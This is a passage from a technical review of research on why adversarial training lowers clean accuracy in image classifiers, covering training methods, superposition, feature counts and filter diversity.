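| Low contrast | 88.9% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Shot noise | 38.6% | 35.2% | 38.8% | 26.2% |

The simplest rule was more accurate on clean, newly collected and low-contrast photographs, but less accurate under attack. Rescaling the values inside a transformer's layers gave a similar result. Making the transformer's rule more complex raised accuracy under PGD from 21.7% to 32.5% but lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by 0.9 points. ResNet-101 was an exception, doing best under PGD at β = 0.9, and results under an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients also followed a different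 pattern. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with separate test images from a shifted distribution, the ResNets did best on average with only slight smoothing.

These results fit the idea that robustness needs a more complicated rule, but the robustness figures are doubtful. None of the networks had adversarial training, and ordinary networks usually score almost zero under PGD at this budget (0.03, or about 8/255). The same ResNet-50 scored 53.9% against a single gradient step but 88.3% against BIM, which takes several. BIM should be at least as strong as a single-step attack, so something about its settings must have made it ineffective.

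Part of the apparent loss of robustness may come from stronger attacks, because smoothing gives attacks more reliable gradients. In a separate test, adversarial examples made with the smoothest ResNet-50 reduced ResNet-101's accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for examples made with the original.

The contrast results don't have this problem, since they involve no attack. They show that a more complicated rule can be somewhat worse at low contrast, but only by about 3 points at most. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks lost around 50 points on a harsher test.

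### Raising clean accuracy with inserted pixels

Another way to study the trade-off is to raise clean accuracy and see whether robustness falls. Bai, Wang and colleagues did this in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) by spreading out the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and filling the gaps with a constant value. In their main experiment, each image grew from 32 by 32 to 160 by 160 pixels, so 24 of every 25 pixels were filler. A ResNet-18 with standard training then reached 95.63% accuracy on clean images, up from 90.47%.

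Bai and colleagues argue that the constant pixels break symmetries among the weights and so make training easier. The network's first layer may be a simpler contributing cause, because it moves across the image two pixels at a time, which discards detail from a 32-by-32 image but much less from an enlarged one. Ilyas and colleagues' standard network reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 without filler.

As clean accuracy rose, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell from 0.07% to 0.00%, a difference of seven images in 10,000. The network had almost no robustness to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much robustness a network loses when its clean accuracy rises.

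In a more informative test, the researchers reset the filler pixels to their original value after the attack. Accuracy recovered to 88.1% under PGD and 86.3% under AutoAttack. They concluded that the loss rises steeply when the filler pixels change, and that most of the attack's effect came from changing them. These pixels never varied during training, so the network did not learn to tolerate changes in them.

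The attack did not account for the reset, so this recovery isn't robustness. An attacker who knew about the reset could concentrate on the real pixels. Another of the study's results shows that changes to those pixels alone can mislead a network. When each image was only doubled in width and height, clean accuracy was still 95.1%, but accuracy under PGD was 0.01% even after the reset.

### Generated training images

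Researchers can use synthetic images to test whether a shortage of training examples causes the drop in accuracy on ordinary images. They usually train an image generator on the original photographs, produce millions of new images, label each one by class, and mix them with the originals during adversarial training.

Comparing two networks with the same architecture gives an idea of the effect of adding synthetic images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the original images, reaching 87.5% clean accuracy and 51.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, trained with 20 million synthetic images, reaches 92.2% and 67.7%. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points below that of RobustBench's standard network, compared with 7.3 points for the network trained without synthetic images.

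Better training techniques account for part of this improvement, but a gain this large on both measures is good evidence that a shortage of examples causes some of the loss of clean accuracy. It is also evidence against a strict limit set by the data, at least at the accuracy that plain adversarial training reaches. The generator learns from the same photographs, so the synthetic images help mainly by giving the network many more variations to learn from.

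Further gains are expensive. The leaderboard's WideResNet-94-16 has about ten times as many weights as the WideResNet-28-10 and trained on 15 times as many synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is only 1.5 points higher, although its robust accuracy is 6.0 points higher. The cost of adversarial training is roughly proportional to

computation per image × images processed × (attack steps + 1),

and the larger network needs about ten times the computation for each image. On ImageNet, the billion-weight transformer ViT-g/14 also combined a larger network with more data. Neither comparison can therefore show how much of the gain came from size.

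The RobustBench scores measure accuracy on clean and attacked images but not on low-contrast or rotated ones, so they don't show whether synthetic images also reduce the accuracy lost on those. There is no obvious reason to expect this, because a generator that imitates ordinary photographs will rarely produce very faint or upside-down ones.

### More varied training images

Altering the existing images is an easier way to add variety. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, using either simple alterations (small shifts and mirror images) or AutoAugment, which can rotate images and change their contrast, brightness and colour. They tested each network on the ordinary test images and on a version altered by AutoAugment.

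| Network and training images | Ordinary images, clean | Ordinary images, under attack | Altered images, clean | Altered images, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, simple | 82.4% | 50.0% | 63.8% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 82.5% | 48.1% | 76.4% | 43.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, simple | 86.7% | 55.6% | 68.2% | 40.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AutoAugment | 86.8% | 54.0% | 82.6% | 49.0% |

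Training a network of the same size with AutoAugment raised accuracy on the altered images by 12.6 and 14.4 points without reducing clean accuracy, and it lowered robust accuracy on ordinary images by less than 2 points. Poor accuracy on altered images is therefore unlikely to be an unavoidable result of making a network robust.

The test is limited because the networks were trained on the same kinds of alteration used in the test, and the scores don't separate contrast from rotation. The scores also don't cover contrast as low as 5% or 10%, where the ImageNet losses occurred.

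Addepalli and colleagues argue that a network needs spare capacity to benefit from varied images. They point to earlier results with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and combines their labels. CutMix raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 on the very large WideResNet-70-16. On the smaller ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. If this holds generally, shortages of data and capacity can both contribute to the problem, and fixing one may bring little benefit while the other remains.

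### Balancing the two goals with TRADES

The training method can also change the result. Plain adversarial training never asks directly for accuracy on unaltered images. TRADES splits the objective into two parts:

loss = cross-entropy on the clean image + λ · the maximum over δ in S of KL(p, q).

Here p is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image and q is its list for the altered one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two lists differ by summing p · log(p/q) over all classes. The first part rewards correct predictions, and the second rewards stable ones, where the probabilities stay the same when the image is altered. The second part doesn't use the label, so a prediction that is wrong but stable adds nothing to it.

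The weight λ decides which part matters more. Take two networks and an image with two possible classes:

- Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 under attack. Its cross-entropy is 0.11 and its KL term is 0.23.
- Network B gives the correct class 0.7, with or without the attack. Its cross-entropy is 0.36 and its KL term is zero.

With λ = 1, A has the lower loss, at 0.33 against 0.36 for B. With λ = 6, a common setting, A's loss rises to 1.46, far above B's. Raising λ therefore makes training favour cautious, stable predictions over confident ones.

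The results below come from Wang and colleagues, who developed RAAT. They used λ = 6 and a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 79.7% / 47.6% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 85.4% / 51.9% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
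| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 55.4% / 24.5% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.8% / 20.0% | 51.1% / 20.0% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES at this setting lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points and raised robustness by about 1 point compared with plain adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet with the larger network, it raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points without reducing robustness. TRADES is mainly a way to choose a balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Where it improves one without harming the other, as on Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training can't have reached the best balance that the data allow.

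### Weaker attacks on borderline images

RAAT builds on an observation by Wang and colleagues about training images near the decision boundary, which the network classifies correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can push across. Weakening the attacks on these images during training barely changed the network's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy, whereas weakening the attacks on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Training with full-strength attacks on borderline images thus seems to complicate the boundary without making the network more robust.

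The method makes two changes to plain adversarial training:

1. It attacks borderline images with only a tenth of the budget.
2. It makes two randomly altered copies of each training image, such as shifted or mirrored ones, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked copies and trains the network to give the blend a prediction that matches the same blend of its predictions for the copies before the attack.

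The aim of the second change is what the researchers call robust alignment. Suppose an attack changes image x by Δ, and h(x) is the output of one layer. Ideally, a fraction μ of the attack should produce the same fraction of the layer's response:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [h(x + Δ) − h(x)].

The network should still respond to small changes in the image, as long as the final label stays the same. This differs from the common view that a robust network should not respond to them at all.

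RAAT improved accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, it raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 points and its robust accuracy by 1.2. It raised WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy by only 0.05 points, less than the variation between training runs, and left it about 7 points below that of a standard network. A wasteful choice of training attacks therefore explains some of the loss in clean accuracy on small networks, but little of it on this larger one.

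Wang and colleagues did not test RAAT under changes in contrast or rotation. Low contrast would be especially interesting to test, because the faint-edge hypothesis predicts that a method that preserves responses to small changes will do less harm there.

### Updating only some of the weights

Adversarial training usually changes every weight in a network. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) examines whether this is necessary. In adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 of ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million weights pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, 5% of the weights received 68% of the total gradient.

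Their method, SAFT, first runs one pass of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients. It then restarts from the original network and trains only those weights. The choice of weights strongly affected clean accuracy. The network reached 82.6% when the weights were selected using gradients from attacked images, 54.3% using gradients from unaltered images, and 52.3% with random selection.

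| Share of weights trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.5% | 40.8% |
| 5% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| 7% | 82.7% | 41.7% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% |

Before adversarial training, the fine-tuned network had a clean accuracy of 96.3% and no robustness. SAFT lowered clean accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 11.2 when every weight could change. Its advantage in clean accuracy is mainly over LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and reached only 79.5%. Combined with TRADES, SAFT did slightly better than full training on clean images (87.0% against 86.2%) and slightly worse under AutoAttack (41.0% against 41.4%).

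In the table, training 1% of the weights was enough for almost all the robustness, but clean accuracy was highest when all the weights could change. Being able to adjust more weights seems to help a network stay accurate as it becomes robust, which fits the smaller clean accuracy losses of larger ResNets. However, freezing weights is not the same as making the network smaller, because frozen weights still contribute to every prediction.

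SAFT's results on altered images are only averages over 15 corruptions. There is no separate figure for contrast and no rotation test. On CIFAR-10-C, the network scored 86.8% before adversarial training, 76.2% after full adversarial training and 74.0% after SAFT. These drops in accuracy are close to those on clean images.

### How robustness changes during ordinary fine-tuning

The trade-off also appears when a model is fine-tuned without attacks. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) took a transformer trained on 14 million ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on new collections in seven ways. They measured accuracy and robustness, at first every 50 steps, and tested robustness using PGD attacks with a small budget of 1/255.

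On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose with it to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The network's size and the training images stayed the same, so neither can explain the fall. Li and colleagues suggest that the network first uses general features from its earlier training and later gains accuracy from fragile features of the new images. They did not identify these features, but the timing is what the fragile-features explanation predicts.

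The researchers fine-tuned networks on one style of image from DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs and sketches, and tested them on the other styles. Fitting the new images more closely as training continued made the networks less robust to attacks, but their accuracy on the other styles followed clean accuracy and did not fall.

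## Measurements of how much of a network is used

Larger networks lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training, so capacity seems to matter. Accuracy figures don't show how a robust network uses that capacity, though. Robust classification may take a more complicated decision rule, which would occupy more of the network, or a robust network may give up useful but fragile features and end up representing less than a standard network does.

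If the first idea is right, more of a robust network's weights should matter to its predictions. If the second is right, the network should encode fewer features. Both can be true if a robust network uses more weights for each feature it encodes.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, tested the first idea on fifty ResNet-50s that differ only in their training method. Nearly all of them come from the collection in which Gavrikov and Keuper studied shape and frequency biases. Gavrikov and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in three steps:

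1. Run the trained network on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and record its class probabilities.
2. Replace one layer's weights with random values of the kind it had before training.
3. Run the same images again and measure how far the probabilities have moved.

The result is the layer's criticality:

criticality = average of [ 1 − p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖) ],

where p is the list of probabilities before the reset and q the list after it. At 0%, random weights do as well as the learned ones. Near 100%, the network favours entirely different classes after the reset. The researchers repeated each reset with three sets of random values, and for a few layers the results still varied widely.

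The first and last layers were critical in all fifty networks, and no layer was dispensable in every one. One 3-by-3 layer in the later part of the network had a criticality that averaged 36% but was 95% in one network.

Fourteen of the networks were adversarially trained, at ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 or ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Their average criticality rose roughly in proportion to the budget, and similarly for both norms. A ResNet-50 has four stages between its first and last layers, and most of the increase was in the first two, which respond to simple patterns such as textures. Criticality rose slightly in the third stage and tended to fall very slightly in the fourth.

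This supports the idea that robustness uses more of the network. Newer training recipes that aim only at higher accuracy also made some early layers more critical, but they left the deeper layers less used.

One weakness of the measure is that it depends on how confident a network is. Suppose there are two classes and a reset lowers the correct class's score by 1. If the network gave this class a probability of 99%, the probability falls to 97%, and the distance between the two lists of probabilities is about 0.0002. If it gave the class 60%, the probability falls to 36%, and the distance is 0.11. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so part of their higher criticality may come from lower confidence rather than greater use of their layers.

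Across all fifty networks, the rank correlation between average criticality and clean accuracy was −0.46, so networks that used more of their layers tended to be less accurate. Without the adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only −0.17. As with the shape and frequency biases, the training budget alone could produce such a correlation, and Gavrikov and colleagues think a causal link is unlikely.

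### Whether heavy use makes a network robust

The network with the highest average criticality was trained with PixMix, an augmentation method that blends training photographs with complex pictures such as fractals, and had no adversarial training. None of its layers was dispensable. If using more of a network were enough to make it robust, the PixMix network should withstand attacks.

Gavrikov and Keuper had already attacked the networks in their collection with 40 steps of PGD. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual budget for ImageNet, because networks without adversarial training are so easy to fool. The last column gives accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy.

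| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Under PGD (0.5/255) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 18.4% | 24% |
| PixMix, 180 passes through the data | 78.1% | 23.0% | 29% |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4% | 22.3% | 29% |
| SimCLRv2 (mostly without labels) | 74.9% | 14.6% | 19% |
| Newer recipe (TorchVision) | 80.3% | 39.9% | 50% |
| NoisyMix (augmentation with noise) | 77.1% | 50.7% | 66% |
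| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 73.7% | 65.1% | 88% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 63.9% | 61.2% | 96% |

PixMix scored less than 5 points above standard training and about 38 points below adversarial training at 4/255. SimCLRv2 is a second counterexample, since its network also had no dispensable layers but was less robust than the standard one. High criticality is therefore not sufficient for robustness. The attack was probably not the strongest possible, because its step size was four times the budget, so each step moved pixel values to the limit. But a stronger attack could only lower PixMix's score.

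High criticality may not be necessary for withstanding the attack either, at least at this small budget. NoisyMix kept two thirds of its clean accuracy under attack, and most augmentation methods raised criticality only a little, though PixMix raised it much more. The network trained with the newer recipe also withstood the attack better than PixMix.

PixMix improved average accuracy on corrupted photographs from 41.1% to 53.0%. So a network can use nearly all of its layers and do well on corrupted photographs while remaining easy to attack. The criticality measurements used only ordinary photographs, and Gavrikov and colleagues leave open whether corrupted images would make different layers critical. An answer would be especially useful for low-contrast images.

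### Simpler neurons

Criticality measures how much a layer matters but not what it detects. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020), Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen examined the layers of three older architectures, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, comparing standard versions with versions adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. They treated each feature map as one neuron and found that neurons in the robust networks were simpler in several ways.

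Many of the robust networks' filters were smoother than those of the standard networks. The researchers measured smoothness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. Average total variation fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. Smooth filters average out pixel noise. When the researchers added noise to photographs, the first feature maps of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth, while those of the standard AlexNet became rougher.

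The researchers labelled each neuron by comparing its feature map with photographs in which people had marked about 1,400 concepts, such as "dog", "sky" or "striped". Each neuron's label was the concept whose marked regions overlapped most with its active regions. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors and increased texture detectors by a third, but reduced object detectors by 20% and detectors of object parts by 26%. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer neurons for dogs and 40 more for sky.

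Neurons in robust networks also responded to a narrower range of concepts. On average, they overlapped at least slightly with 22.4 concepts, compared with 26.1 for neurons in standard networks.

Robust networks have more texture detectors than standard ones, even though they rely more on shape. To see how these detectors are used, Chen and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and counted how many answers changed on images with conflicting shape and texture. In the standard AlexNet, texture detectors mattered almost twice as much for answers based on texture as for answers based on shape. In the robust one they mattered about equally for both, so a detector of stripes or curves can evidently help a network recognise an outline.

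Chen and colleagues argue that if each neuron does less, a robust network needs more neurons to compute an equally complicated function. This would reconcile the two ideas about capacity, because the network would represent simpler things but use more of its neurons. It would also explain why larger networks lose less accuracy. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of neurons, and the fall from 26.1 concepts to 22.4 is modest.

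Simpler detectors alone do not make a network robust. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs repainted in random styles also gained colour and texture detectors and lost object detectors. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 12.3% under PGD attack, below the standard network's 18.4%.

### More features than neurons

The idea that robust networks represent less has its clearest form in research on superposition, the encoding of more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. In this account, a feature is a direction in the space of neuron values and does not need a neuron to itself. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer holds the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. A later layer can read feature j by projecting this sum onto vⱼ:

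reading of feature j = aⱼ + the sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The second part is interference, which is zero when all the feature directions are at right angles. Only 20 such directions fit in 20 neurons, so with more than 20 features, some directions must overlap. This does little harm on ordinary inputs as long as most features are absent from most inputs, because few overlapping features are then active at once.

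An attacker can exploit all the overlaps between features at once. If 20 neurons represent 100 features, with directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlaps between the first feature's direction and the other 99 add up to 100/20 − 1 = 4. With the first feature itself unchanged, a random change of ℓ2 size ε to the other 99 typically shifts its reading by about 0.2ε. The worst change of the same size shifts it by 2ε, ten times as much.

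*Toy Models of Superposition (2022)* found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack when superposition formed. It inferred that a robust network would have to give up superposition and would be less accurate because it represented fewer features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether attacks exploit the overlaps. In small classifiers with more classes than neurons, they used the class directions to calculate the most damaging change to the input, then compared it with the change that the PGD attack found. The two changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. Random changes scored 0. Networks for photographs can also have more classes than neurons in the layer that feeds the class scores. ResNet-18, for example, computes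 its 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 values.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, a rule that averages thousands of weak features collapses under attack even though there is no superposition, because each feature has its own input.

### Changing superposition and robustness in small networks

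Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a stronger claim, that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested it on small networks that squeeze 100 numbers through 20 neurons and then try to restore them:

h = Wx, restored x = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each of the 100 numbers is one feature. The columns of W have length about 1 for features the network represents and near zero for features it drops. Dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20 therefore gives the number of represented features per neuron.

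Researchers first varied superposition and measured its effect on robustness. A network represents more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so they trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 100% and 10% of the time. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per neuron, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

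The next experiment varied robustness and measured the effect on superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per neuron at a given feature rarity, and the average interference between features was half as large in the networks compared. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

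The evidence from photographs is weaker, because nobody knows the true features of an ImageNet network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each activation of a layer from a few of them. Autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions per activation rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of a standard one. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

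A robust network's activations may simply vary in fewer ways, in which case a short list of directions would describe them better whether or not features overlap. The simpler neurons that Chen and colleagues found make this a real possibility. It is also not quite clear which network they measured. The stage widths they give, from 256 to 2,048, belong to ResNet-50, while ResNet-18's run from 64 to 512.

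Their other result on photographs fits the superposition account better. Under PGD, an average of 351 dictionary directions were active in the last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many interfering features. In earlier layers, the number rose by only 10% to 40%.

If superposition is the main cause, then a network of fixed size can become robust only by representing fewer features. Gorton and Lewis call this trade-off fundamental and unavoidable. A larger network could represent more features without overlap, so increasing the size would in principle recover some of the lost accuracy.

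### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to find out which features adversarial training removes. Elimadi used the same kind of small network, with 100 features and 20 neurons, but divided the features into 30 strong ones, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak ones were meant to represent non-robust features.

After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones at all four levels of rarity tested. Standard training dropped no features at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes the network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer to represent.

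Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. The attack budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. By a rough calculation, inputs have an average length of about 9 to 14, so the attacker's budget is about 0.9 to 1.4. The weak features in a typical input have a combined length of only 0.5 to 0.7, so the attacker can erase all of them at once. A single strong feature, when present, has a value of at least 4.7, which is too large for the attacker to remove. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the network's error, because its contribution to the squared error is 900 times smaller than a strong feature's.

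Small size alone does not explain the outcome, since standard training kept the weak features at two of the four levels. The experiment shows that adversarial training can remove features that lie entirely within an attacker's reach. It does not show that the features lost in photographs are of this kind, or how many there are. The definition that Ilyas and colleagues gave also requires a feature to be useful for predicting a label, and no feature here is, because the network only copies its input.

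Elimadi calls the weak features an approximation and notes that results can be sensitive to the ratio between the two strengths. The four levels of rarity come from the range in which adversarial training consistently drops more features than standard training, so they provide little evidence of how general the effect is.

### Counting effective features

The prediction that robust networks have fewer features did not hold in a broader set of tests. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, developed a way to count features in a trained network without knowing them in advance. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer and calculate each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is

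F = exp(H), where H = −(the sum over i of pᵢ · ln pᵢ).

H is the entropy of the shares. Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, F falls to 2.6, because the layer mostly uses one direction. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, so a layer with two neurons and four effective features has a degree of 2. In small networks whose true features were known, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the actual degree of superposition.

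The researchers then trained networks of many sizes against PGD on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training sometimes reduced the number of effective features and sometimes increased it, depending on how hard the task was for the network:

- With only two classes to tell apart, the number of features grew, in some cases to twice that of standard training. With ten classes it tended to fall, by as much as 60%.
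- Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task. With 512 neurons they gained features, even with ten classes.
- Fashion-MNIST, the harder collection, produced larger reductions than MNIST.

Bereska and colleagues report that a network prunes its features when capacity is scarce, as the superposition account predicts, but becomes robust by adding features when capacity is abundant. In the latter case, robustness does not require representing less, which contradicts the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable.

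In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers, hardly changed in the middle layers, and grew up to fourfold in the last two stages. When the researchers cut the width of every layer to a quarter, the growth disappeared and the early reduction became weaker. They suggest, but did not test, that the network prunes the simple patterns in early layers because attackers can easily exploit them, while it can safely expand the more abstract features in later layers.

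These results fit the finding that wider ResNets lose less clean accuracy on ImageNet, since a network with room to add features may not have to give up as many useful ones. They may also be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's results. Telling 1,000 classes apart is a hard task for a ResNet-18, so under Bereska and colleagues' account it would be closer to the scarcity regime.

This evidence has several limitations. The training budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets for pixel values between 0 and 1, as is usual on MNIST, even the smallest is about three times the normal CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, and the pattern may differ at that smaller budget. The link between width and expansion in ResNet-18 is based on only four widths. Some results also went against the general trend. With three classes, for example, moderate adversarial training added features, but stronger training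 removed them.

The count also depends on the autoencoder. A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading F as a literal number of features.

### Fewer features but not always a smaller circuit

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether a network with fewer features also uses fewer of its connections. The experiment used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. Language models differ greatly from image classifiers, but the experiment is relevant here because it measured features and connections in the same networks.

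Elimadi trained two copies of the model further on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one against attacks that slightly alter the numbers representing each word. Both copies then completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Both were right more than 99% of the time, so a difference in skill could not explain any difference in how they worked internally.

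The robust copy had simpler representations. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error, and 26% fewer dictionary features were active at the relevant words (1,196, compared with 1,612 in the standard copy).

The second measurement was the size of the circuit, the set of connections that carries out the task. Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 connections by importance, kept the top k at their normal values and gave all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is then

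faithfulness = (score with k connections − score with none) / (normal score − score with none),

where the score measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. The table gives the number of connections needed to reach each level.

| Faithfulness | Standard copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy needed more connections than the standard copy to imitate the behaviour roughly, but far fewer to imitate it closely. At 95%, the standard copy needed about half of its connections and the robust copy about 6%. Elimadi tested only a few values of k, so copies that tied at 1,000 could differ by several hundred. The other robust versions, trained with different attack strengths, also needed fewer connections at 90% and above, as did the robust copy in a pair trained on different text.

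Elimadi requires at least 85% for a proper circuit, and by that standard the robust copy's circuit is never larger than the other copy's. But the number of features still doesn't predict the size of the circuit. The robust copy has 26% fewer features whatever the level, while its circuit ranges from the same size as the other copy's to an eighth of the size.

### Why the measures need not agree

Criticality, feature counts and circuit size can move in opposite directions, even though all three seem to measure how much of a network is in use. In the early layers of ResNets, adversarial training raised criticality and reduced the number of effective features. In the late layers, criticality barely changed while the number of effective features grew up to fourfold. These results come from two studies that used different ResNets and images, so they aren't directly comparable, but they don't contradict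 each other.

Resetting a layer shows how much the rest of the network depends on it, which can differ from how much information the layer carries. If an early layer detects only a few kinds of edge, but every later layer builds on those edges, resetting it ruins the predictions. A late block in a ResNet could add hundreds of new features that slightly refine the answer, yet resetting it would do little damage, because each block adds its output to its input and most of the information bypasses the block.

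Unlike the other two measures, circuit size concerns a single task. A network might need few connections to pick the right name in a sentence and still use all of its layers across all its tasks. Circuit size also depends on how closely the circuit must match the full network's behavior, as the results for GPT-2 show.

High criticality is therefore not evidence against the claim that robust networks represent less, and a low feature count doesn't suggest that they have unused capacity. Neither measure shows whether a network needed the features it lost for clean accuracy. One could test this by training the same architecture at several widths, with and without attacks, and checking whether the loss of clean accuracy shrinks at the width where adversarial training stops removing features and starts adding them.

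## Whether diverse filters make a network robust

Convolution filters are easier to compare than features because researchers can read them directly from a network's weights, whereas counting features requires an autoencoder whose settings affect the count. In their 2022 survey, Gavrikov and Keuper examined the 3-by-3 filters of 71 adversarially trained networks, 615,863,744 in all, and compared them with the filters of standard networks of the same architectures. The robust networks had more varied filters. If this variety makes them robust, training for it directly might avoid some of the accuracy loss.

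### Three measures of a layer's filters

Sparsity is the share of a layer's filters that do almost nothing. A filter counts as sparse if its largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in the layer, ignoring signs.

Variance entropy measures how evenly the remaining filters vary across the possible patterns. A 3-by-3 filter is a list of nine numbers, or a point in a nine-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds nine perpendicular directions in this space, starting with the one along which the filters vary most. If aᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

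H = −(the sum over i of aᵢ · log₁₀ aᵢ).

When every filter is the same pattern at a different strength, one direction has all the variance and H is 0. When all nine directions have equal shares, H reaches its maximum of log₁₀ 9, or 0.954. Suppose one direction has 67% of the variance and the other eight split the rest evenly, at about 4.1% each. Then

H = −0.67 · log₁₀(0.67) − 0.33 · log₁₀(0.041) ≈ 0.57.

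Higher entropy isn't always better, because untrained filters have random weights with no preferred direction and so score close to the maximum. In *CNN Filter DB*, an earlier collection of 1.46 billion filters from 647 networks, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) derived a threshold above which they call a layer random. The threshold is about 0.94 for a layer with 192 filters, and the average layer in the collection scored 0.69. They conclude that a good network has almost no sparse filters and that every layer has fairly high entropy, but below the threshold.

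Orthogonality compares whole filterbanks. A filterbank consists of all the filters that contribute to one output map, so a layer that reads 64 maps has 64 filters in each bank. The measure is

orthogonality = 1 − the average of |cosine of the angle between two filterbanks|.

It is 1 if all the banks are at right angles, and 0 if they all produce the same map at different strengths.

### More variety, mainly on CIFAR

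The difference is easiest to see when all the filters are pooled. The table shows the percentage of the variance in each direction and the entropy calculated from these percentages.

| Networks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
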